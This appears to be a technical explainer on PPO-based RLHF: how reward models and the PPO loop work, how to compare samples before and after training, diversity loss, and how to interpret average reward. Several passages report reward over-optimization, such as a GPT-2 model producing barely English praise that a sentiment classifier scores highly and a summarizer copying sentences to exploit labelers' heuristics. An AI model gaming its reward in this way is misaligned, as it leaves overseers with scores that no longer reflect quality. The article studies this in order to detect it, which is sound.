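# Comparing a Language Model's Responses Before and After PPO Training: Does Higher Reward Mean Better Responses?

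## What does PPO change in a language model, and what is the reward?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a model by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it, and within a few years researchers at OpenAI were using it to train language models. For a language model, each trial is one response to one prompt. The reward is a score that a second model, the reward model, gives the response. The reward model learns to score responses by training on people's choices between pairs of responses. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

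PPO changes the language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities, so it has some probability of giving any particular response to a prompt. PPO raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly. The average reward almost always goes up because the algorithm optimizes for it, but that doesn't necessarily mean the responses are better.

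*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, shows how large the change can be with an example chosen for its shortness. In the post, a 20-year-old man wants tips for his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach. Before PPO, the model's summary said he was going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asked what to bring and do. After PPO, the summary mentioned that this was his first ever date, that he was cycling there, and that he was nervous and excited, but it left out that he had just met her. Most readers would probably prefer the second summary, but that is a judgment call, and PPO training relies on a very large number of such judgments made without a person involved.

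### From written examples to a reward model

The process starts with a pretrained model, which continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a pretrained model might continue with more questions about capitals. To make the model answer questions more reliably, supervised fine-tuning trains it to predict, token by token, good responses that people have written to a set of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that made the recipe standard.

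The fine-tuned model is the starting model for PPO, and so the "before" in any before-and-after comparison. The reward may already have influenced it. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, chose their final fine-tuned model by its score from a reward model.

The next step is to collect comparisons. Models, mostly the fine-tuned ones, produce several responses to the same prompt, and a labeler (someone hired to judge them) marks which is better. Comparing responses is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Stiennon and colleagues showed their labelers two summaries at a time and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

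To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

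The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It doesn't have to be as big as the model it grades: Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a language model with 175 billion. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, written θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

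Here y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the rejected one, that pair adds 0.13 to the sum being averaged, and if it scores it 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. The pairs it gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on the weights. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so they affect the scores only to the extent that they influenced the labelers' choices.

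### The PPO loop

From here on the reward model stands in for the labelers. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for PPO carried no human labels at all. Training begins with a copy of the starting model, which becomes the tuned model, and repeats four steps many times over:

1. The tuned model writes responses to a batch of prompts, sampling each token from its current probabilities.
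2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and outputs one number, r(x, y). Half-written responses get no score.
3. The original starting model, whose weights stay fixed, computes how likely it would have been to write the same text. The training program subtracts a penalty for the difference.
4. PPO updates the tuned model's weights, making some tokens more likely in their context and others less.

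To decide which tokens to credit in the last step, PPO uses another network, the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If the result is better than predicted, the token's "advantage" is positive and PPO raises its probability; if it is worse, PPO lowers it. The loop therefore runs four large networks (the tuned model, the starting model, the reward model and the value model), which is a large part of why PPO is known for needing a lot of compute and memory.

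The quantity that PPO maximizes combines steps 2 and 3. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues give, with the names changed slightly, it is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

R(x, y) is the full training reward for response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model responds to x with y, and π_start(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how heavily departures from the starting model count in the full reward.

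Suppose a response has 50 tokens and the tuned model is 22% more likely than the starting model to write each of them. These differences multiply, so the tuned model is roughly 20,000 times more likely to write the whole response. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.5, which reduces a score of 2.0 to about 1.5.

The logarithm can be negative for a single response, which turns the penalty into a small bonus, but its average over all the responses the tuned model might write can't fall below zero. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

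According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the tuned model from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some basis in human judgment. Liu and colleagues write that without the penalty, the model may drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better, a failure known as over-optimization. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model, while a smaller one gives it more room to increase reward. However, the penalty is the same for equally large moves toward better or worse answers.

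PPO's own contribution is clipping, which keeps each update small. The algorithm takes a few update steps on each batch and, for every token, tracks the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the update was pushing, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, lists a clip range of 0.2, so a token that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling gets no further push upward beyond 0.12 until the next batch. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty limits the total.

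The same implementation logs the reward model's score, the KL divergence and the penalized total separately. A chart labeled "reward" could show either r or R, so it is worth checking which. Here, "reward" alone means r, the score before any penalty is subtracted.

### Reward, approval and quality

Developers want high rewards only as a means to getting good responses. Reward and quality are also distinct from approval, which lies between them and is the opinion of people who look at the responses. The three are easy to confuse because they agree in ordinary cases.

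Reward is an estimate of approval, and Ouyang and colleagues measured its accuracy. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which suggests that the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler's opinion would have.

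Those percentages, however, measure accuracy on comparisons that labelers made, and most of the compared responses came from models that had not yet been through PPO. PPO trains the model toward whatever scores highest, which may be text of a kind that no labeler compared. The percentages don't show how accurate the scores are for such text. This is a large part of why Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

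Approval, in turn, is an estimate of quality, which here means whatever the developers want from a response. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that faithfully convey a post to somebody who can't read it. Ouyang and colleagues wanted responses to be helpful, honest and harmless. Labelers' judgments can fail to match these goals in several ways. The labelers for InstructGPT had not written the users' prompts, so they had to guess what users wanted. Their criteria also changed. The researchers put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on judgments that had put helpfulness first.

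In an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback to the labelers. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). So developers can narrow the gap between labelers' approval and quality, at least for short summaries of posts that a labeler can read in full. It's less clear that the same effort would work for a long technical answer with a hard-to-spot mistake.

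An imperfect estimate of human approval can still be useful to optimize. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare models' summaries with human-written ones. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on the reward 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Optimizing the reward had raised approval considerably, but the researchers needed a separate round of human judgments to show this, because the reward model's scores could not.

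### Where PPO stands in 2026

PPO is no longer the default. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced a major version of a training library with 3 million downloads a month, describes two shifts in the field. The first was to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. The second was to methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's value model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models.

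Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks the library's PPO trainer as experimental, while the stable part now includes trainers for DPO and GRPO. Hugging Face says it promotes methods based on how much they are used relative to the maintenance they need, so the experimental label isn't a judgment of how well PPO works.

The source of the reward has changed more than the choice of algorithm. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward model with a check of whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Such a check can also have flaws, but it doesn't estimate anyone's approval. Developers still use learned rewards for tasks that are harder to check. Lambert describes the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as a mixture of checkable problems and general preference reward models.

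GRPO and its relatives can use either kind of reward. When the reward is learned, replacing PPO with GRPO changes how the model is optimized but not what the reward measures, so evaluators still need to check whether a higher score means a better response. It is still tempting to skip that check. Hugging Face's engineers complain in their announcement that people watch the reward curve go up, see that a few samples look better, and convince themselves that the run is working.

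## How should samples from before and after training be produced and read?

Reading responses from both models is the most direct way to see what PPO changed, though a few samples that look better are weak evidence of improvement. How much a reader can learn from the samples depends on how the developers produced and picked them. The best-known example is Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial notebook for the company's TRL library. It tunes GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write favorable film reviews, and it ends with a table of responses from before and after PPO.

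### The film-review table

The starting model is GPT-2 with some extra training on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. Each prompt is the first two to seven tokens of a real review, and the model continues it for 4 to 15 tokens, about a sentence. A small sentiment classifier takes the place of the reward model. It gives each text a raw score for "positive" and another for "negative", and the "positive" score is the reward.

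After about two hours of training on one graphics processor, the notebook draws 16 prompts at random. Each model writes one response to each prompt, and the classifier scores all 32.

| Reward over 16 prompts | Starting model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.157 | 1.686 | +1.53 |
| Median | −0.547 | 2.480 | +3.03 |

We need to know the classifier's scale to interpret these numbers, and the notebook gives two reference points. The sentence "this movie was really good!!" scores 2.557, and the same sentence with "bad" scores −2.727. Using both class scores, the classifier gives the first sentence about a 99% probability of being positive and the second about a 99% probability of being negative. On this scale, the starting model's average was close to the middle, with the median on the negative side. The tuned model's median response scored almost as high as the positive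 example sentence.

The mean and the median moved by very different amounts because the scores were skewed in opposite directions before and after training. Before training, at least half of the responses scored −0.547 or lower, and the mean was above zero only because some of the others had clearly positive scores. After training, the top eight of the 16 responses each scored at least 2.48, so together they add up to at least 19.8. All 16 add up to about 27, which leaves at most 7.2 for the other eight, an average of no more than 0.9. PPO seems to have moved many responses close to the top of the scale but left others with much lower scores, which pull the mean down.

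The tuned model's mean alone can mislead, because the 16 reviews were probably not all mildly favorable. *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a Weights & Biases report on a run of the same task, describes a similar pattern over time, with a broad range of mediocre reviews in the first ten steps and a solid band of high rewards later.

### How good is the table as evidence?

The notebook gets some important parts of the comparison right. Both models continue the same 16 openings and sample tokens in the same way. The program draws a length cap for each prompt and applies it to both models, so neither has more room to write praise.

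The prompts are less satisfactory because they come from the data used for training. The PPO loop uses 79 batches of 256 prompts, or 20,224 of the 24,895 in the dataset. The notebook then draws its 16 prompts from the whole dataset, so on average 13 of them would already have appeared in PPO. This overlap probably matters little here, since a prompt may be as short as "This film is the best" and the loop uses each one at most once. It would matter more for a model trained many times on the same long questions.

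A single response per prompt is a bigger limitation. Both models choose tokens at random, so a second run would give different text and different scores. Some of the 16 changes are bound to be luck, and the table can't show which. (How many comparisons it takes to average out the luck is a matter for the section on judges.)

The scorer is the most serious problem. PPO trained the model to raise this classifier's score, so the score can't reveal the classifier's mistakes, but reading the responses can. *Lvwerra's workspace*, a public log by the developer whose GPT-2 model the notebook starts from, shows 50 responses from another run, where scores go up to about 4.3. Of these, 22 score above 4, and several of the 22 are hardly English. One, which scored 4.11, reads "film is elaborative, and the story paints skillful, the the tone". Another, which scored 4.17, continues "It's a shame that" by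 declaring the film the best ever. The classifier rewards the words of praise in both responses.

The log also shows an error in the other direction. The classifier reads the prompt together with the response, so a model can lose points for an opening it didn't write. One response to the prompt "This movie was total cheese" highly recommended a film but scored −1.91. Comparing the two models on the same prompt removes much of this effect, but comparing their average scores over different prompts would not.

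Rafailov and colleagues found the same weaknesses when they tested DPO, the method they introduced in 2023, on the film-review task. In an appendix that HackerNoon reprinted as *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, they explain that they switched to larger models because the default ones generated low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

### Why the reward is nearly the goal here

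Even so, a higher score in this task usually means that the model is doing more of what its developers wanted. They wanted positive sentiment, and the classifier had learned to detect it from reviews labeled positive or negative. A reader can also tell whether a 15-token sample is favorable without knowing the film.

The notebook is modeled on a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which the reward came from human comparisons. Labelers preferred the tuned model's positive continuations to plain GPT-2's 88% of the time. The same project had a less encouraging result in summarization, where the tuned models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but OpenAI suspected that it also exploited labelers' reliance on simple heuristics.

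A general assistant is even further from the film-review case. A good answer to a medical question must be correct, complete enough to act on and clear to the person who asked, while a good poem needs none of those things in the same sense. Good responses therefore share no single visible property. Reading a response isn't always enough to judge it, because some of what matters has to be checked with a source, a calculation or a test.

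The film-review recipe works just as well in reverse. Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB-neg (LM + RL)* describes a GPT-2 that another developer tuned with PPO to write negative reviews. A rising reward curve from that run would look just like the original one, but it would mean that the reviews were becoming more negative.

### A protocol for producing and reading samples

The table's weaknesses suggest a better procedure, which costs little compared with the training run itself.

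1. **Set prompts aside before training.** Neither the reward model nor PPO should have used them, and preferably the supervised fine-tuning shouldn't have either. They should resemble what users will ask. A second set from a different source helps to show whether a change carries over: Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles too.
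2. **Give both models identical decoding settings.** These are the rules for turning a model's probabilities into text, including the length cap. For an assistant, the cap should be high enough that most responses end by themselves. The film reviews usually break off in the middle of a sentence.
3. **Draw several responses to each prompt from each model.** Researchers who study variety typically draw 10 or 16. Even four or five would show whether a good response is typical or a lucky draw.
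4. **Include checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. The notebook notes that its run probably ended before the KL divergence reached its target, so the "after" column shows a model that was still changing. Running the same prompts through a few checkpoints shows when a habit appeared and what the reward was at the time. Hugging Face's current PPO trainer logs sample responses ten times per run by default.
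5. **Let a random number generator pick what people read.** It should do so before anyone has looked at the responses. Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB-pos*, the description of an earlier film-review model, prints three before-and-after pairs, and the reward rises in all three. It doesn't explain how anyone picked them, so they illustrate the change without showing how common it is.
6. **Hide the labels and shuffle the order.** The notebook's columns have the headings "before" and "after", with the rewards alongside, and a reader who knows which response should be better will tend to find reasons for it. The reader should see two unmarked responses in random order and write down a verdict and a reason before seeing the rewards.
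7. **Then read the extremes.** These are the tuned model's highest-reward responses and the prompts where the reward rose or fell the most. If PPO has found a flaw in the reward model, the top of the list is the likeliest place to see it.

The verdicts on the extremes need a separate tally because those responses were chosen by their reward. They help find problems, but only the random set can show how often those problems occur. Reading the extremes is also useful for the starting model. One of its responses in the *GPT2-IMDB-pos* examples scored 3.30, even though it begins by calling something a "heavier, woodier example of Victorian" architecture, which doesn't sound like praise for a film. This suggests the classifier already had a quirk before PPO began.

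Temperature complicates the use of identical decoding settings. At temperature 1, a model samples each token from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always outputs the most likely one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

PPO often concentrates probability much as lowering the temperature does. At temperature 1, the tuned model may make fewer odd choices partly because its sampling has become less random, and developers could get that benefit from the starting model by lowering its temperature. Repeating the comparison at a lower temperature tests for this. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for every model in their final human evaluations because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. That gave the starting model a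 fair chance, but a model at temperature 0 gives only one response to each prompt, so the evaluations couldn't measure variety.

### Reading one pair closely

In Stiennon and colleagues' beach-date example, a careful reader will find four details in the tuned model's summary that are missing from the starting model's: the date is the man's first, it is tomorrow, the two are cycling there, and he is "a bit nervous and excited".

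The additions make the summary look better informed, but a reader has to check each one against the post. In the post, he calls it his first ever date and adds that he has had a girlfriend for three years without any "actual dating". He also says that the date is tomorrow and that they are cycling, a 30-minute ride. The summary makes his nerves sound mild, but he writes that he is "really nervous and excited" before saying that he is "a bit scared". A reader couldn't find this small error by comparing the two summaries with each other.

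Omissions are harder to notice because they leave nothing on the page to check. The tuned summary leaves out that the two have only just met. Neither summary mentions that they have already danced and held hands, although the poster says this makes the date unlike a standard first date. The tuned summary does include "Thanks!", which fits the tone of a Reddit post but gives no information about the situation. It is only slightly longer than the starting model's summary, at 28 words to 25.

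The human-written summary in the dataset is also unreliable as a reference. It calls him "terrified", which is too strong, and describes the date as his first after three years in a relationship, which sounds as if he is returning to dating after that relationship.

It helps to judge each response on several qualities separately. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate coverage (how much of the important information is there), accuracy (whether the post supports each statement), coherence and overall quality. In this example, the tuned summary arguably has better coverage and slightly worse accuracy. Across the whole evaluation, the tuned models scored higher on all four ratings, most clearly on coverage. The pair is therefore a fair illustration of the main improvement, although the random samples that the researchers also published better show typical behavior.

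### What one response per prompt hides

Suppose the starting model could summarize the beach post in ten quite different ways, and the tuned model writes nearly the same good summary every time. A reader who saw one response from each would see two decent summaries and couldn't tell that the tuned model's responses vary less. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, illustrates the problem with three responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Each story would seem fine alone, but all three begin with "Dr. Amelia" and have her looking after an elderly or ailing relative.

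The PPO objective itself pushes toward this. The distribution over responses that would maximize the average full reward, KL penalty included, has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π* is the ideal tuned model, and ∝ means "proportional to". Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, scoring 0.1 more than another summary multiplies a summary's probability relative to the other by about 7, and scoring 0.5 more multiplies it by about 22,000. Real runs stop well short of this ideal, but they move toward it, and a difference of 0.1 between two good summaries may be just noise in the reward model.

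Kirk and colleagues measured the effect by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter model, both before and after PPO. They compared the summaries for variety in wording, meaning and logic (whether the summaries contradict or imply one another). Among summaries of the same post, variety in wording and meaning fell sharply, while variety in logic hardly changed. They also compared single summaries of different posts, to see whether the tuned model's summaries were similar in manner whatever the input. Variety across posts fell too, but much less.

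Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for four small models in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They drew ten summaries per post at temperature 1, then measured the share of distinct word sequences across the ten and how similar the ten were in meaning (1 would be identical). The reward comes from the reward model used in PPO training. Each entry gives the value before PPO, then after.

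| Model | Distinct word sequences | Similarity of meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 → 0.213 | 0.538 → 0.702 | −0.52 → 0.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 → 0.118 | 0.544 → 0.760 | 0.62 → 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 → 0.172 | 0.550 → 0.697 | −0.31 → 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 → 0.228 | 0.565 → 0.666 | 2.32 → 3.33 |

In every case, the reward rose and the summaries became more alike. The first column exaggerates the loss of variety because longer texts repeat more sequences. With a correction for length, Gemma-2B's wording score fell from 0.844 to 0.735 instead of halving. On general instructions, the wording results were mixed, and Gemma-7B's uncorrected score rose slightly, but responses became more similar in meaning for all four models.

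Sun and colleagues also tracked one model during training. The variety of its responses dropped early and stayed low while the reward kept improving, so a developer who compared only the last two checkpoints would have missed the drop.

The evidence conflicts on whether a stronger KL penalty increases variety. Sun and colleagues got more variety but less reward when they raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075. Kirk and colleagues found that raising β reduced both variety and the reward model's benefits.

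More recent work supports the general finding but shows that other training stages also reduce variety. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced variety in most of the settings it tested. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the open model Olmo 3 after each stage of training, on 15 kinds of task. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety in meaning, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the version that answers directly, the same three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points respectively.

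Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a method related to GRPO, with checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so these figures don't show that PPO with a learned reward is harmless. They still show why the "before" model should be the one PPO started from. Comparing the finished assistant with the original pretrained model would attribute to PPO losses that came from earlier training stages.

A model can lose variety without losing quality, because some of the variety in a weaker model's responses comes from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 38% of the apparent narrowing remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. On grade-school math problems, the pretrained model was right in 56% of single attempts and the final reasoning model in 93%, but given 16 attempts, each model solved nearly every problem at least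 once. Training had mostly made the model more reliable. In story writing, the finished models produced much more uniform stories, but a judge model still preferred them to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety, describes a similar result by Shypula and colleagues for open-ended programming. Preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike, but their working programs did a wider range of things, mainly because more of the programs worked.

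How much the remaining loss of diversity matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one summary of one post may never notice it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the supervised model may be better for writing stories, or for inventing many different attacks to test another model's safety. An evaluator who has several responses per prompt can discard the bad ones from each model, then count the different good answers left.

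## What does a rise in average reward tell us by itself?

Reading samples is slow, so most results tables reduce the comparison to one number, such as a rise in average reward from 0.4 to 1.4. That number would be easy to misread even if the reward model made no mistakes. A gap of 1 between two responses to the same prompt has a definite meaning, but an average gap of 1 over many prompts has a vaguer one. A gap between averages from different prompts or different reward models may be meaningless.

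### Which rewards can be compared

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose we add a number c(x) to every reward, where c(x) depends on the prompt x but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For any two responses to the same prompt, the added number cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry model predicts preferences from this difference alone, so the predicted preferences and the training loss stay the same. We therefore can't tell from comparisons of this kind which c(x) is right. For example, c(x) could be +5 for every cooking question and −3 for every programming question. The reward model would still rank recipes correctly against recipes and programs against programs, but it might score a terrible recipe above an excellent program.

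The offsets also cancel in the change in average reward when both models answer the same prompts, but not when the prompts differ. If cooking questions make up half of the first set and 60% of the second, the offsets alone raise the average by 0.8. The same problem affects a reward curve from training, since each batch contains new prompts. If the batches are random, the offsets only add noise to the curve, but if the dataset is sorted by topic, they could produce a trend.

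*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much scores differ between prompts in six published reward models. On the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings. On average, people rated the responses to different prompts about equally, while the reward models scored the responses to some prompts much higher than those to others. For five of the six models, a score cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of an older dataset, HelpSteer, kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because the two datasets drew on different sources.

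The levels do carry some information. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, then selected the top 30% of all responses. The subtraction doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank against each other. But on HelpSteer, where human ratings do differ between prompts, it made the selected responses less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores had evidently helped to identify prompts with better responses, even though training on pairs doesn't require this. Comparing rewards across prompts may therefore work for a particular reward model, but developers would have to test this.

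Reward models can differ in scale as well as in offset, which makes it hard to compare gains between them. A gain of 2 under one reward model may be smaller, relative to the spread of its scores, than a gain of 1 under another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides each reward model's margins by the standard deviation of its scores to remove these differences in scale, which it treats as arbitrary.

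The zero point also differs between papers. Before PPO, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their rewards by one constant so that the labelers' own written responses averaged zero, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with human-written summaries. A positive average then means that the reward model scores the responses higher, on average, than the human-written ones. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) instead describes an extra loss term that pulls all scores toward zero to keep reward-model training stable. Zero is then roughly the middle of the scores for the training responses, whoever wrote them.

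One constant for the whole dataset can't determine the offsets for individual prompts. A term that penalizes large scores affects them more, since for any one pair the penalty is smallest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. Labelers could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this and argues that such comparisons can even improve label quality.

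### From a reward gap to a predicted preference

For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring one. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but adds less to the probability than the point before it.

| Reward gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

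Raising a response's reward from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Both steps increase the average reward by the same amount.

These percentages are right only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that responses it scores 1 point higher win about 73% of the time. Overfitting can make the model poorly calibrated. The reward models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, and for general chat their average loss was below 0.04. A model that gives every preferred response a 96% chance of winning has a loss of about 0.04. Human labelers rarely agree that often (for InstructGPT it was 73%), so gaps of that size would overstate how likely a new labeler is to choose the higher-scoring response.

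Developers can check calibration by grouping held-out human comparisons by reward gap and measuring how often people preferred the higher-reward response in each group. If that response wins only 65% of the time when the gap is 1, the true log odds are about 0.6 rather than 1, so the reward gap overstates how strongly people prefer it.

Calibration can also change during PPO. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were compared. PPO changes which responses the model writes, so a conversion that was accurate for the starting model's responses needs to be checked again on the tuned model's.

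### How the mean can mislead when the reward model is perfect

Suppose the reward model is perfectly calibrated and each model answers the same ten prompts once. On six prompts the tuned model's response scores 0.5 lower than the starting model's, and on the other four it scores 2.0 higher. The average reward rises by 0.5:

(6 × (−0.5) + 4 × 2.0) / 10 = 0.5

Yet the tuned response has the lower reward on most of the prompts. To predict the win rate, we have to convert each gap to a probability before averaging. A response that is 0.5 behind still wins 38% of the time, and one that is 2.0 ahead wins 88% of the time:

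(6 × 0.378 + 4 × 0.881) / 10 ≈ 0.58

The predicted win rate is 58%. Converting the average reward gap of 0.5 directly into a win rate would give 62%, which is correct only if every prompt improved by the same amount. If the changes were more uneven, the tuned model's predicted win rate could fall below 50% with the same average gap.

| Change in reward on ten prompts | Mean change | Prompts with higher reward | Predicted win rate |
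|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 on all ten | +0.5 | 10 | 62% |
| −0.5 on six, +2.0 on four | +0.5 | 4 | 58% |
| −1.0 on seven, +4.0 on three | +0.5 | 3 | 48% |

A results table that gave only the mean would show the same gain for all three models. But the first is a little better at everything, while the third is much better at a few things and worse at most others. Developers would probably want to know which kind of model they had before releasing it.

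Uneven changes seem common in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. DPO is a different method and loss isn't reward, but PPO also optimizes an average, and its objective doesn't prevent reward from falling on some prompts.

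Developers can fix this by reporting the distribution of paired differences. For each held-out prompt, they subtract the starting response's reward from the tuned response's, then publish a histogram along with the mean, the share of prompts where reward fell, and the predicted win rate. If each model wrote four responses per prompt, each prompt gives 16 pairs, and each pair's difference should again be converted to a predicted win probability before averaging. Separate summaries of the two models can't replace this distribution. In the film-review table, for instance, the median reward rose by 3.03, but the median of the paired differences is generally a different number.

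### What the training log can confirm

Hugging Face's guide to its PPO trainer lists the raw score as `objective/scores`, the KL divergence as `objective/kl`, the KL penalty as `objective/non_score_reward`, and the score minus the penalty as `objective/rlhf_reward`. Another entry, `policy/approxkl_avg`, is easy to confuse with `objective/kl`, but it compares the model with its previous version, so it can stay small while the model drifts far from where it started.

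The guide calls `objective/rlhf_reward` the ultimate objective and says it "should keep going up" if training works as intended. The score alone is a poorer test of the optimizer. Suppose the score rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 20. With β at 0.05, the penalty rises from 0 to 1.0, so the score minus the penalty, which is the total PPO maximizes, is still 1.0. Because this total depends on β, we can't use it to rank runs with different values of β.

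The average score can rise simply because more responses end properly. The guide recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that doesn't, and its example command sets this amount at 1.0. If a developer plots scores after the deduction, and the share of unfinished responses falls from 40% to 5%, the average rises by 0.35 although the reward model's own scores haven't changed. The log's count of end-of-text tokens helps to detect this.

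A rising total shows that PPO is finding responses whose extra reward outweighs the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is useful to know because PPO often fails to do so. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) used TRL's PPO code to tune a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 72 settings that varied the data, the objective, the source of the preference signal and β. In 19 of them, the tuned model won less than half of its comparisons with the starting model. In the eight settings with the ordinary RLHF objective and a learned reward model, it won 55% to 70%. Across the 72 settings, win rates tended to be higher when training loss was lower, but the researchers found no such link between win rate and the choice of objective or β.

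The judge in those experiments was the same model that had labeled the training comparisons. The results therefore show that successful optimization produces responses that this model prefers, but not that its preferences were right. A training log can't show that either, because every quantity in it comes from the reward model or from the language models' own probabilities.

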